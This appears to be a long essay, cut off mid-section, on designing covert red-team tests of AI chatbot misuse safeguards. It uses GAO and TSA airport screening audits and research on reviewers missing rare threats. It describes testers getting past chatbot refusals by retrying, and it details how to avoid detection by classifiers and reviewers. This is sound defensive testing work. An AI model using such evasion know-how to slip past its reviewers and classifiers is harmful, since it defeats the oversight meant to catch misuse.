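GAO had been running covert tests for two decades before it tested chatbots. GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes a team of investigators, auditors and analysts, set up in 2005, that tested federal agencies without notice at the request of Congress. Afterwards the team told the agency's officials about the covert operation, shared the results and, if necessary, suggested remedies. GAO (2007) called the outcome "irrefutable evidence" of how agencies cope with threats under live conditions.

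If an investigator gets through even once, that proves getting through is possible, whether the investigator ran four tests or 400. The airport audits and the chatbot test both prove this, but they are much weaker as measurements of how often screening fails. The 70 attempts at airports narrow the failure rate to a fairly small range, while GAO's four tests narrow it very little.

According to Roth, his airport auditors were untrained, and GAO's investigators presented themselves as people who knew little about AI. Neither group needed the resources of a state or a laboratory to succeed, but both had time to prepare and nothing to fear if they were caught.

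The largest difference between the airport and chatbot tests is that chatbot users can retry. A passenger caught with a weapon can't rejoin the line, so one attempt at an airport is one pass through the checkpoint. A chatbot user can ask again a few seconds after a refusal, and GAO's investigators did. An attempt in their test therefore includes an unknown number of blocked requests followed by one that got through. A chatbot filter could have a better detection rate per encounter than a checkpoint, and almost everyone who persists could still get past it. To make the numbers comparable, a tester would have to publish the number of requests and the hours spent along with the result, or end the test at the first suspension.

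Airport and chatbot tests also sample different things. Seventy attempts at eight airports involve many officers, some better than others, and the failure rate averages over them. Every user of a chatbot gets the same few models and classifiers, so running the same test from 70 accounts would mostly repeat one measurement, apart from the randomness in the model's answers. Results vary with the topic, the tester and the version of the product. A budget for 70 chatbot tests would be better spent on many topics and several testers than on many accounts with the same script.

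Shared software also affects how long a test result stays accurate. When TSA retrains its officers, checkpoints improve one at a time, and the improvement may fade. An AI company can improve or weaken its classifier for all users in an afternoon. The products behind the four failures of spring 2026 had already changed by the time the public read about them. The 2015 airport results probably stayed fairly accurate for longer, since the scanners and most of the officers were still there the following month.

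## How to keep a test covert and close to a real attack

TSA has run covert tests of its own screening since September 2002, and auditors have documented many mistakes in how it ran them. Most of these mistakes would be easy to repeat in a test of an AI service. They concern who tests, what the testers try, where and when they try it, who knows beforehand and which results count.

### Who does the testing

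For years, airport staff ran many of TSA's tests by recruiting local people to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, roughly 6,500 times a year nationwide. GAO reported in 2016 that TSA began to doubt the results because detection rates at some airports looked too high compared with rates at others on the same tests. In fiscal year 2015, TSA hired a contractor to run the same type of test independently at 40 airports.

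The contractor finished its first round in October 2015. Its results differed from the local ones at most of the 40 airports, and officers did worse against the contractor's testers. TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates had probably been too high. The rates are secret, so outsiders don't know by how much.

This was a natural experiment, and the contractor's tests came after the local ones. Officers might have got worse in between, but that seems unlikely. The Department of Homeland Security had ordered retraining for every officer in June 2015, and the news of the 67 failures had just embarrassed the agency, both of which should have made officers more careful. The contractor's testers may also have been better at concealing items. But TSA already suspected that officers often knew when they were facing a local test, and it thought the contractor's first results supported this.

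Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the officers wouldn't recognize. One airport used state and local government employees and customs personnel, and a smaller one used new hires, the National Guard and the FBI. Zenko, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *How Not to Red Team* that such people may look or behave like government employees in line. Testers who sympathize with the officers may also give themselves away unintentionally, and some may warn people they know.

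Even if officers only occasionally recognize the tester, this can distort the results a lot. Suppose officers detect 40% of real threats, but in one test out of three they recognize the tester and then always find the item. The measured detection rate will be 60%.

The gap narrowed when TSA extended the contractor's work by six months. TSA then replaced the local program in 2016. Airport teams still ran tests but could no longer recruit testers from the airport they were testing. About 30 TSA employees in six headquarters teams traveled to airports where they didn't work and repeated some of the same scenarios.

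In its 2019 report, GAO compared results from headquarters and local testers, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. In all three six-month periods, headquarters testers recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than local testers, both for items on the body and in carry-on bags. Each time, the gap exceeded the limit in TSA's standard for reliable results.

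Part of the gap could come from better officers at small airports, because GAO included local tests from those airports and the headquarters teams generally don't visit them. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since TSA's own calculation used only airports that both groups had tested, and its officials also acknowledged the differences.

GAO staff also watched some tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the test, which was routine there. At another, an officer said colleagues often recognized local tests because officials hid the items in the same bag every time. Officers passed all three local tests that GAO watched but failed many of the 19 headquarters tests. Three tests is a very small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if officers knew when a local test was happening.

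In fiscal year 2018, TSA began evaluating its airport security directors partly on whether the gap between local and headquarters detection rates was small. The incentive is reasonable, but a director can close the gap in two ways. Local tests can become more secret, which lowers the local rate, or officers can learn to spot the headquarters testers, which raises the headquarters rate. TSA officials said that the gap had generally narrowed by early 2018, but judging that claim requires knowing which rate had moved.

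An AI company's own safety staff are the equivalent of local testers. Reviewers may know their names or notice that the company pays for the account. A script that five testers paste into five accounts is the equivalent of the reused bag. It is better to use outsiders who buy ordinary paid accounts and write their own messages from a common scenario.

In-house tests are cheaper than outside ones, and a company can keep running them if outsiders repeat a sample of them. About 90 attempts per group give an 80% chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 50% and 70%. For rates of 50% and 60%, the same chance requires about 390 attempts per group.

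### Why the checked-baggage results agreed

For checked bags, the headquarters and local results in GAO's 2019 comparison were close enough to meet TSA's standard in all three periods. GAO didn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that officers who screen checked bags don't usually see the passenger. In the procedure GAO described in 2008, the tester hands the bag over at the airline's ticket counter, and TSA officers screen it afterwards. The officers therefore can't recognize the tester, and an official standing at the passenger checkpoint doesn't alert them to the test.

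If this is right, the agreement on checked bags also helps to explain the gap at checkpoints. About 80 local teams built their own test items, partly from parts they bought themselves, and GAO thought that differences in construction might affect the results. But local teams built the items for checked bags too. Recognition at the checkpoint fits both results better, because checked bags should also have shown a gap if the local teams' items were generally easier to find or headquarters testers were generally better at hiding things.

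This conclusion is uncertain. An officer who opens a checked bag can recognize it from an earlier test. If officers found nearly all of the items in checked bags, or hardly any, the two groups' results would agree however badly the secret was kept. The detection rates would settle this, but they are classified.

On an AI service, a classifier that reads only the text of a message has no direct information about the sender, much like the officer who sees only the bag. A company could therefore compare results from in-house and outside testers at each layer. If the classifier blocks both groups' requests equally often but reviewers ban their accounts at different rates, the reviewers have probably been recognizing their colleagues.

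### What the testers try

Security Operations, the TSA office that ran both groups of testers, chose its scenarios mostly by professional judgment. It didn't use the agency's formal risk assessments or work with intelligence agencies. TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 attack scenarios through the dedicated PreCheck lanes, where passengers keep their shoes on and laptops in their bags. One of the 30 scenarios the office planned for fiscal year 2017 used such a lane. GAO also found that the items the office tested at checkpoints didn't reflect the threats in the assessment.

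The office replied that its tests were meant to cover the whole range of screening procedures, including those that officers often get wrong, such as pat-downs. That is a sensible way to find out who needs training, but the failure rate then measures performance only on the office's scenarios. It could be much higher or lower for the attacks that TSA considers likely.

TSA's other testing office, Inspection, bases its tests on current intelligence and the risk assessment, and tests only attacks that would kill people. Its resources are limited, so it generally doesn't test weaknesses that are already well known. But an attacker may know about those weaknesses too, and GAO found that TSA was slow to resolve them. A failure rate that leaves them out may be too low. Testers could keep testing a few known weaknesses until they are fixed, and report those results separately.

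Results should also be broken down by difficulty, because if the mix of easy and hard tests changes from year to year, the overall pass rate will change even if officers perform the same. The old local program had basic, intermediate and advanced tests, and most were intermediate. TSA expected low pass rates on its hardest tests and, according to GAO's 2008 report, didn't plan to set performance measures for them, which is defensible.

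Testers of an AI service would naturally start with the company's own assessment of how people could misuse its product and the misuse it has already caught. They should also cover any route with lighter screening. Some services may have an equivalent of the expedited lane, such as accounts the company has approved for sensitive research.

Inspection gives its testers detailed background stories to explain their travel. On an AI service, the account history serves the same purpose. OpenAI's reviewers look at a user's behaviour over time, so an account opened yesterday and used only for violent requests is unusually easy to catch. A real attacker's account may contain two years of ordinary requests, such as recipes and homework. Testers should therefore use their accounts for ordinary purposes for at least several weeks before the test. They should also test some new accounts, because some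 attackers will open one just for the attack, and keep the two sets of results separate.

### Where and when they try it

GAO warned in 2008 that Inspection's national results were only a snapshot and couldn't measure performance, because the office hadn't used probability sampling. Since its redesign in 2016, Inspection has drawn airports at random from the size categories it wants to test, so that it can apply the results to airports it didn't visit. For one scenario in fiscal year 2016, it ran 280 tests at larger airports. If the attempts were independent, 280 tests would estimate a rate near 50% to within about six percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because attempts at the same airport share officers and supervisors.

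Before the redesign, some of Inspection's testers kept returning to the same airports, where officers could get to know them. Testers now have to wait a set period before returning to an airport. The teams also test several checkpoints at the same time and leave after the first round. Inspection's managers told GAO that once the officers at one checkpoint know about a test, nothing can reliably stop the news from reaching the other checkpoints.

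The time of day matters because a real attacker can wait for the busiest hour. When TSA started its local program in 2007, it set the percentage of tests that airports had to run at peak and off-peak times. In later guidance, TSA told local coordinators to vary the hour and day of the month so that officers wouldn't get used to a schedule.

Random sampling carries over to an AI service quite well. Reviewers work in different shifts and languages, and some may work for contractors, so testers should spread their attempts across all of these. Simultaneous testing carries over badly because flags from ten accounts may end up in the same queue, whereas checkpoints are physically separate. Ten similar conversations in one afternoon would look like a test or a coordinated attack, so it is probably better to send a few a week, on different topics. The company may update its model or classifiers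 during this longer test, so testers need to record the date and product version for every attempt.

### Who knows about it

On April 28, 2006, a TSA communications office sent 388 of the agency's employees an email with the subject "Notice of Possible Security Test". It described how undercover testers worked and what one of them looked like. The testers were from the inspector general's office and had just visited the third of 14 airports. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), a senior TSA official took steps to recall the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people read it. Four recipients worked at three of the airports still to be tested. Several senior officials knew about the email, but none told the inspector general.

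TSA denied that the email had compromised the tests. It argued that airport police had spread the warning first, that the tests covered airports rather than TSA's operations, and that the employee who sent the email hadn't meant to tip anyone off. The employee said he had thought the testers might be unauthorized people from outside the government. The inspector general's office answered that nobody at TSA had alerted the police or the agency's own intelligence staff, which one would expect them to do if they had believed the threat was real.

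The inspector general is more convincing about the motive, but the motive hardly matters for the test, because an officer who has read the warning is harder to surprise. TSA's stronger point is that nobody has published evidence that the email changed any result. The failure to tell the inspector general's office about the email afterwards was more serious, because the office could have changed its testers or methods for the other 11 airports. Anyone whom testers tell about a covert test should therefore have a duty to report a leak at once.

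Some people have to know about a test in advance. GAO reported in 2008 that, for safety reasons, Inspection typically told the airport police about half an hour before a test and the airport's security director five minutes before. The inspector general's office decided to keep giving directors advance notice, as a courtesy from an outside body and to avoid conflicts with airport operations. The courtesy is understandable, but earlier notice gives word of the test more time to spread.

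Recording how many ordinary passengers officers search on test days and on other days can help show what kind of leak has occurred. If officers know only that a test will happen that day, they will probably search more people, so detections and false alarms will both rise. If they recognize the tester or the bag, detections will rise but false alarms won't.

At an AI company, neither the reviewers nor their managers should know about the test. One or two people outside the review team can hold a sealed list of the test accounts. Engineers must not mark these accounts as safe to keep testers from losing them, because then the test can't measure whether the accounts would be banned, and reviewers may be able to see the mark. Testers should expect to lose accounts and budget for replacements.

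### Which results to discard

In 2008 Inspection had a rule that made its results look better than they were. If a tester got an item through because a metal detector or other machine didn't respond, the office declared the test invalid and didn't record the equipment failure in its database. Officials said the simulated item might have been badly made, in which case the machine shouldn't have responded. They added that a government laboratory was responsible for the equipment. But GAO pointed out that the laboratory didn't test machines in operation at airports.

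Suppose testers make 100 attempts. Machines miss the item in 20 of them and officers miss it in another 30, so half of the attempts succeed. If the office discards the 20 equipment failures, it will report 30 failures in 80 tests, or about 38%. This may be a fair measure of the officers, but a real attacker could get through because of either kind of failure.

The officials' worry about faulty items is legitimate. A better way to deal with it is to run each item through a machine the testers know is working, before and after the test, and discard the attempt only if the item fails that check. Testers should publish the number of discarded attempts and the reasons, so that readers can recalculate the rate.

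Inspection now writes down its exclusion rules before testing starts, so nobody can choose them later to get a particular result. One rule excludes an officer who has already faced the same item. The office also has to report a confidence interval with every detection rate.

Testers of an AI service will face many doubtful cases, which are much easier to score honestly if the rules are set in advance. The service may go down during a conversation. The company may close an account because of a payment problem or a breach of its regional rules, which shouldn't count as detecting an attack. A reviewer may get the same scenario twice. A company may also close a tester's second account after linking it to the first. This may mean that a layer is working as intended, even though it looks like a leak, and the tester should count it as a detection unless the link exists only because of how the test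 was run.

### Permission and a safe ending

TSA's testers have legal authority because the 2001 act that created the agency provides for operational testing of screeners. GAO tests at the request of Congress. A private tester who asks a chatbot for help with an attack usually breaks the terms of service, and on some subjects and in some countries may commit a crime. Such a tester needs legal advice and, in most cases, written permission from the company. At least one person at the company will then know about the test, and that person should have no influence over the reviewers or how the systems treat the test accounts.

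Airport tests have a clear end point. In the procedure GAO described in 2008, testers identified themselves as soon as an officer found the item. If officers missed an item in a checked bag, the testers also identified themselves immediately, to keep the bag from going to the aircraft.

A chatbot test can produce a harmful answer or lead the police to investigate an innocent tester. To limit the harm from dangerous answers, testers should stop as soon as an answer meets the agreed standard for a failure. Only the experts who score the answer should have access to it, and the testers should delete it when the company no longer needs it for repairs. To prevent needless investigations, whoever holds the sealed list can check it against every referral that reviewers decide to make, just before the referral goes to the police. If the account belongs to a tester, the referral stops there and counts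 as a hit. This check has to be quick because most referrals will concern real users and some will be urgent. It would let a company test its reviewers' decisions to call the police without wasting police time.

### How mistakes show up in the data

Few of these signs are conclusive, so the last column gives another explanation to rule out.

| Mistake | Sign in the data | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
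| Staff recognize the testers | Outside testers get through more often than in-house testers, mainly at layers where staff see the person or account | The two groups tested different sites or months |
| Testers reuse a bag or script | Detection rises with each repeat and drops when the item or wording changes | Staff have learned to find that one threat |
| News spreads during a visit | The first attempt at a site succeeds more often than later ones | Later attempts fell in quieter hours |
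| Someone warns staff of a test | Detections and false alarms rise together on test days | A real security alert on the same day |
| Teams build items differently | Results vary more between teams than chance would explain | Some sites really are better |
| Scenarios ignore likely attacks | Routes in the risk assessment have few or no attempts | The assessment is out of date |
| Testers drop known weaknesses | The failure rate falls when the list changes, without any repair | The new scenarios are simply easier to detect |
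| Testers discard inconvenient results | Most of the excluded attempts are misses | The test items were faulty |
| The company exempts test accounts | No tester loses an account, while customers with similar requests do | The testers stopped before the slower layers acted |
| Account histories are unrealistic | New accounts get bans much more often than older ones for the same requests | The company deliberately treats new accounts more strictly |

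## How to test whether human reviewers catch rare threats

A covert test that sends reviewers too many threats can make them look better than they are, even if they never find out about the test. People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it could affect anyone who reviews a long queue of mostly harmless items.

### Why people miss more when threats are rare

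In the best-known demonstration, from 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search for targets in cluttered pictures, somewhat like the images an airport screener sees. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

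The usual explanation is that rarity shifts two thresholds. The decision threshold is how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a threat, and the quitting threshold is how long they will search before deciding there is nothing to find. When nearly every item turns out to be harmless, people want more evidence and stop looking sooner.

The evidence for the first shift is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). The decision threshold moved by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological effect, while d′ barely changed. The 1.8 may be too high, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. But it would take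 a great deal of missing evidence to reverse the direction of the shift.

An experiment by Fleck and Mitroff shows such a shift. Ten volunteers searched for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average miss and false alarm rates. The measure c is the position of the decision threshold, −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]/2. A higher c means the searcher is more reluctant to call something a threat.

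| Pictures with a tool | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The miss rate tripled, although the volunteers could tell a tool from a toy as well as before. Teaching them what tools look like would therefore not address the cause of the 31% miss rate.

The role of early quitting is less clear. In the same experiment, volunteers answered about a quarter of a second faster on the pictures leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit, which suggests that haste contributes. But when Wolfe's group penalized volunteers for answering too fast, the miss rate stayed fairly high. In a later simulated baggage search with a threat in 98% of the bags, false alarms rose although people did not get faster at saying yes, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Schneier's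 *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). So the decision threshold can move without anyone hurrying. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also rejects early quitting as the explanation, at least for moving displays. Telling reviewers to take their time is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Most of this research used prevalences between 2% and 5%, and misuse reviewers may face much lower ones. The main evidence from below 1% comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for prohibited items in simulated X-rays of bags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that, in about 200 million trials, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item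 effect*, found that detection rose with the logarithm of frequency. If so, doubling an item's frequency from 0.1% to 0.2% improves detection about as much as doubling it from 5% to 10%.

These frequencies are for each kind of item, not for threats as a whole. Players get less practice with items they rarely see, so part of the gap may come from poor recognition. This combination of rarity and little practice is realistic for a misuse reviewer, who may see fraud every hour and an attack plan once a month. Test results should therefore be reported separately for each kind of threat.

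The low-prevalence effect may well have contributed to the 67 failures in 70 airport attempts, and Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, suggest that it may be responsible for them. But those tests covered machines as well as officers, and the effect doesn't explain why a scanner fails to alarm.

### Whether the misses are only slips

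Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often notice rare targets but miss them through slips of habit. Someone who has pressed "no" hundreds of times may press it again and realize a moment too late that there was a target. They gave ten other volunteers a key that reversed the previous answer. Corrections cut these volunteers' miss rate at 2% prevalence from 27% to 10%, the same as their miss rate at 10% prevalence. False alarms stayed extremely rare, which supports the slip explanation, because volunteers who had merely lowered their threshold for reporting a target should have produced more of them.

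The result hasn't held up well as a general explanation. Peltier and Becker write that two later studies failed to replicate it, and that Mitroff himself later reported the low-prevalence effect in data from the phone game. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, offer a reasonable way to reconcile the findings: slips explain the extra misses in easy searches, but in harder ones people still miss rare targets even when they can correct or must confirm their answers.

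Fleck and Mitroff (2007) thought slips were unlikely in radiology because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They also cited a laboratory study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Afterwards, six radiologists read all 100 cases at high prevalence. The miss rate for these cancers was 30% in the clinic and 12% in the later reading, according to HealthManagement's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

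The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists presumably knew that the later reading was part of a study, and because with only 50 cancers the clinical figure is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. Still, accidental responses are unlikely to explain an 18-point gap among specialists who read slowly. A reviewer who spends minutes on a conversation is more like these radiologists than like a volunteer who presses a key every three seconds. A button that reopens a closed case is still worth having because it takes little effort to add.

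### When rarity makes people see more threats

In 2018 Levari and colleagues described an effect in the opposite direction. They showed people colored dots one at a time, ranging from blue to purple, and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, recount that people also judged more neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare, and objected to more ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer affected by it would treat more harmless conversations as threats as real threats became scarce.

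Feedback may determine which of the two effects appears. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls, either with or without feedback. The 106 people who were told after every answer whether they were right missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. Among the 98 who got no feedback, the miss rate did not reliably change, but false alarms rose when targets were rare.

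Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can infer from feedback. People who are repeatedly told that their "no" answers are correct learn that targets are rare. Without feedback, they can't tell whether targets are rare or they are missing them, so they may say yes more often to be safe.

Their own experiment asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal white blood cells, which are often a sign of leukemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rare, though the shift was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, rarity had little or no effect on either group. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a similar pattern in a large online study of skin lesions. The effect without feedback was slightly reversed in that study, but not statistically significant.

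In their pooled results, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer increased the shift in the decision threshold by about one standard deviation, but the confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly two standard deviations. They also note that concept change has not reliably appeared in visual search, although Cox, a co-author, had reported signs of it there about two months earlier.

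Reviewers can learn that threats are rare without getting feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave their volunteers no feedback, but the volunteers still missed more of the rare tools, probably because a message on the screen told them how common tools would be. Lyu and colleagues cite other experiments in which people who knew the prevalence missed more rare targets without any feedback. The miss rate therefore probably depends on how rare reviewers believe threats to be.

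Misuse reviewers know from experience that serious threats are rare. Any feedback they get is also likely to be lopsided. A user banned by mistake can appeal, and a successful appeal shows that the reviewer was too strict, but a missed threat usually goes unnoticed unless there is an attack. Both the expectation that threats are rare and the lopsided feedback should push reviewers towards missing threats. Concept change is a bigger concern for vague categories such as "worrying" conversations, because it is most consistent where people have no clear standard. It increases false alarms, so a covert test that counts only misses wouldn't reveal it.

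### Whether the effect holds for text

Nearly all of these experiments used pictures, but misuse reviewers mostly read text. The closest study to their work is Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018). Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy again followed a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer.

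At 1%, each participant received only three attacks, so we can learn something about the group from the results but almost nothing about any individual. The effect could also be smaller among reviewers, because their whole job is to look for misuse, whereas clerks have other work to do with their email.

There is some evidence that people also miss rare targets in tasks that don't involve searching a cluttered picture. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals failed to detect fake IDs when fakes were rare. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* reports that 116 trainees were no less susceptible to the effect than novices. If rarity shifts the decision threshold for faces and fingerprints, it probably does so for text too, though not always in the same direction.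 In the concept-change experiments, rarity made people judge research proposals more strictly. The direction probably depends more on what reviewers know about the prevalence than on whether they are judging text or images.

There seems to be little direct evidence on content moderators, security analysts and people who oversee AI systems, so a company should measure the effect among its own reviewers rather than use a figure from radiology. It should also log how much of each conversation reviewers open, because stopping early is riskier with long texts. A conversation can be harmless for a hundred messages, and a reviewer who expects to find nothing may stop before reaching the harmful one.

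### One threat in 1,112 flags

Sawyer and Hancock point out what they call a prevalence paradox: the more attacks an automatic layer removes, the more likely the person checking what gets through is to miss those that remain. This applies most directly to someone who sees only what a filter has let through, such as a clerk reading email. Reviewers at an AI company mostly see what a classifier has flagged, so attacks are more common in what they review than in the overall traffic, though they may still be very rare.

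Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a month, of which 100 are real misuse. A classifier catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 100,000. Reviewers then see one real threat in about 1,112 flags. The prevalence of real threats has risen roughly 900-fold, from one in a million, but is still under 0.1%, lower than in almost all of the laboratory research. A reviewer who reads 200 flagged conversations a day would see a real threat about once every five or six working days.

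To raise the prevalence to one in ten while still catching 90 threats, the classifier could produce only about 810 false flags. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about eight in a million.

Raising the classifier's threshold is a poor way to make one flag in ten real. If the model of two overlapping bell curves applies to the classifier, a threshold that strict would reduce the number of threats it catches from 90 to about 47. Even perfect reviewers could then stop only about 47 threats, whereas reviewers who miss 30% of the original 90 would stop 63. The classifier needs better evidence, perhaps from the account's history, so that it can drop false flags without dropping threats.

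A company could also sort the queue by the classifier's score. If the score is informative, the top of the queue will contain most of the real threats, and the reviewers assigned to it will see threats much more often. But threats will be even rarer in the rest of the queue, where reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them.

### Which remedies work

Psychologists have tried many ways to help people find rare targets more often. The ones that work mostly do so by lowering the threshold for reporting a target, so false alarms rise too. The table compares three remedies and the extra reading each would require for the 100,090 flags in the example.

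| Remedy | Misses | False alarms | Additional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert test conversations until one item in ten is a threat | Probably fall | Probably rise | About 11,000 conversations |
| Insert bursts of frequent threats with feedback | Fall, but the effect wears off within a few dozen items | Rise | About 40,000 conversations |
| Give every flag to a second reader | Fall if the two readers miss different threats | Depend on how the readers settle disagreements | About 100,000 conversations |

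Chen and Howe compared inserting test items with adding second readers. Volunteers searched for a letter T that was present in 4% of the images. In one condition, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements, much as in breast screening in Victoria, Australia. In the other, one person read each image, but the queue included enough extra targets to raise the prevalence to 44%. The volunteers knew about these extra targets and got feedback on them. Each searcher's workload was the same in both conditions.

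The odds were about nine to one that the inserted items led to a higher hit rate than double reading, and six to one that they led to more false alarms. The evidence for better discrimination was weak, at about three to one. The inserted items also led to more hits and more false alarms in a second experiment, which used images more like real tumours. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

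The trade-off may be better for misuse review. If a careful investigation follows before anyone bans the user or calls the police, a false alarm takes up some staff time and causes a delay. If the reviewer's decision takes effect at once, a harmless user loses their account. In the example, if the reviewers' false alarm rate rose from 1% to 2%, another 1,000 harmless users would be affected each month.

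The inserted threats also have to resemble the ones that matter. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe's group in which people found more of a rare tool when another tool was common. But a water bottle in 44% of the images didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Banning spammers all day therefore probably doesn't make reviewers any better at noticing someone planning an attack. Writing 11,000 convincing conversations a month would be a lot of work, though about 920 would be enough to raise the prevalence to 1%.

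TSA already tests its officers by inserting fictional threats into their X-ray images, but this doesn't guarantee good results. Fox News (2015) reported that 501 of one airport's 830 officers failed in a single month, which TSA called an anomaly. It is also easy to waste the data. In 2016, GAO had to recommend that TSA collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and analyze them nationally.

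Bursts need fewer threats at any one time. In an experiment by Wolfe's group, people searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Ten blocks of 40 images interrupted this search, and in those blocks half the images contained a target and people got feedback. They missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%, but false alarms rose, so their ability to tell targets from harmless items stayed about the same. According to Chen and Howe, bursts did improve this ability in studies of professionals, including newly trained airport baggage screeners, whom Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2013, and laboratory staff who look for cervical cancer. The main problem is that the benefit fades quickly, so a reviewer reading 200 conversations a day would need several bursts.

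Adding a second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same threats. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of threats independently would together miss only 9%, but Wolfe's group found that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. In 2021, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips reported in one of the papers that Caruso and colleagues pooled that double reading does reduce misses of rare targets. *Errors in visual search* suggests why results might differ. Misses of clearly visible targets were almost completely random, so another look should catch many of them, whereas people missed more of the faint targets consistently. A company can find out which kind of miss its reviewers make by sending every test conversation that one reviewer missed to a second reviewer, who shouldn't know that it is a test.

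Misleading feedback can also help people find more targets. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which researchers told volunteers they had missed a target in 20% of the cases where they had correctly said there was none. The volunteers then found more targets but also raised more false alarms. A company probably couldn't deceive its own reviewers like this for long, and they probably wouldn't trust its feedback afterwards.

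The remaining option is to choose reviewers who are good at finding rare threats, since people differ widely in this skill. In one study that Peltier and Becker cite, three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own tests of 141 students, the best predictor of a student's score at 10% prevalence was the student's score at 50% prevalence, with a correlation of 0.67. Short tests of memory and attention were much weaker predictors. A quick test with many threats can therefore help a company choose reviewers, but it can't measure how many threats they will miss at work.

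### How to measure misses without flattering the reviewers

The quickest way to test reviewers is to give them 100 conversations, half of them dangerous, and count the misses, but this can understate how often they miss threats in their normal work. The radiologists' later reading was a test of this kind, and their miss rate was 12%, compared with 30% in the clinic.

A better test would follow Evans and colleagues, who spent nine months in the clinic, by adding test conversations to the ordinary queue so slowly that the prevalence of threats hardly changes. In the example, ten test threats a month would raise it from one in 1,112 to one in 1,001. Measuring a miss rate near 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 threats, so at that rate the test would last eight months. Sending all 80 in one month would nearly double the prevalence, to about one in 589. Threats would still be very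 rare, but if detection depends on the logarithm of their frequency, doubling the frequency would still affect detection.

Testers should count only the test conversations that reach a reviewer, because a threat that the classifier misses doesn't measure the reviewer's performance. They should also add conversations that experts agree are harmless but that the classifier flags, which would serve the same purpose as the 50 normal mammograms. These provide the false alarm rate, which a covert test normally lacks and which testers need to calculate d′ and c. If d′ is low, reviewers need better training or more context. If d′ is good but c is high, reviewers can recognize threats but are too reluctant to act, so inserted threats or bursts are more likely to help. Harmless test items don't raise the prevalence of threats, so testers can send as many as the reviewers have time for.

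Reviewers shouldn't learn their results until the test is over, because hearing about each missed threat may change how common they think threats are. If a company permanently inserts test threats as a remedy, it can also use them to measure the miss rate. That rate will be fairly accurate for real threats if the two look alike, since reviewers see both in the same queue, but it will apply only while the company keeps inserting test threats.

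A company can measure the low-prevalence effect among its own reviewers by running both a slow covert test and a session full of threats. The covert test should come first, because a session full of threats could make reviewers more willing to flag items and so lower the miss rate in any covert test that began soon afterwards. Lyu and colleagues found a lasting effect in the opposite direction. Some of their novices first judged cells with feedback, ending with a stretch in which abnormal cells were rare. They then stayed reluctant to call cells abnormal through the next 120 cells, without feedback, even though half of those were abnormal.

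## How to test whether reviewers lean too heavily on automated flags

A classifier has usually flagged a conversation before a reviewer opens it, and the screen may show a score, a category or a highlighted message. A good flag saves time and directs the reviewer to the right place. But reviewers may trust a flag, or the absence of one, without checking enough, which psychologists call over-reliance or automation bias. They may also see so many false flags that they start to dismiss real ones, which is known as under-reliance, alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect.

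A single miss rate can't show whether reviewers rely too much or too little on automated flags, so it can't show whether they need to trust the flags less or more.

### Three failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the review data | Comparison that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
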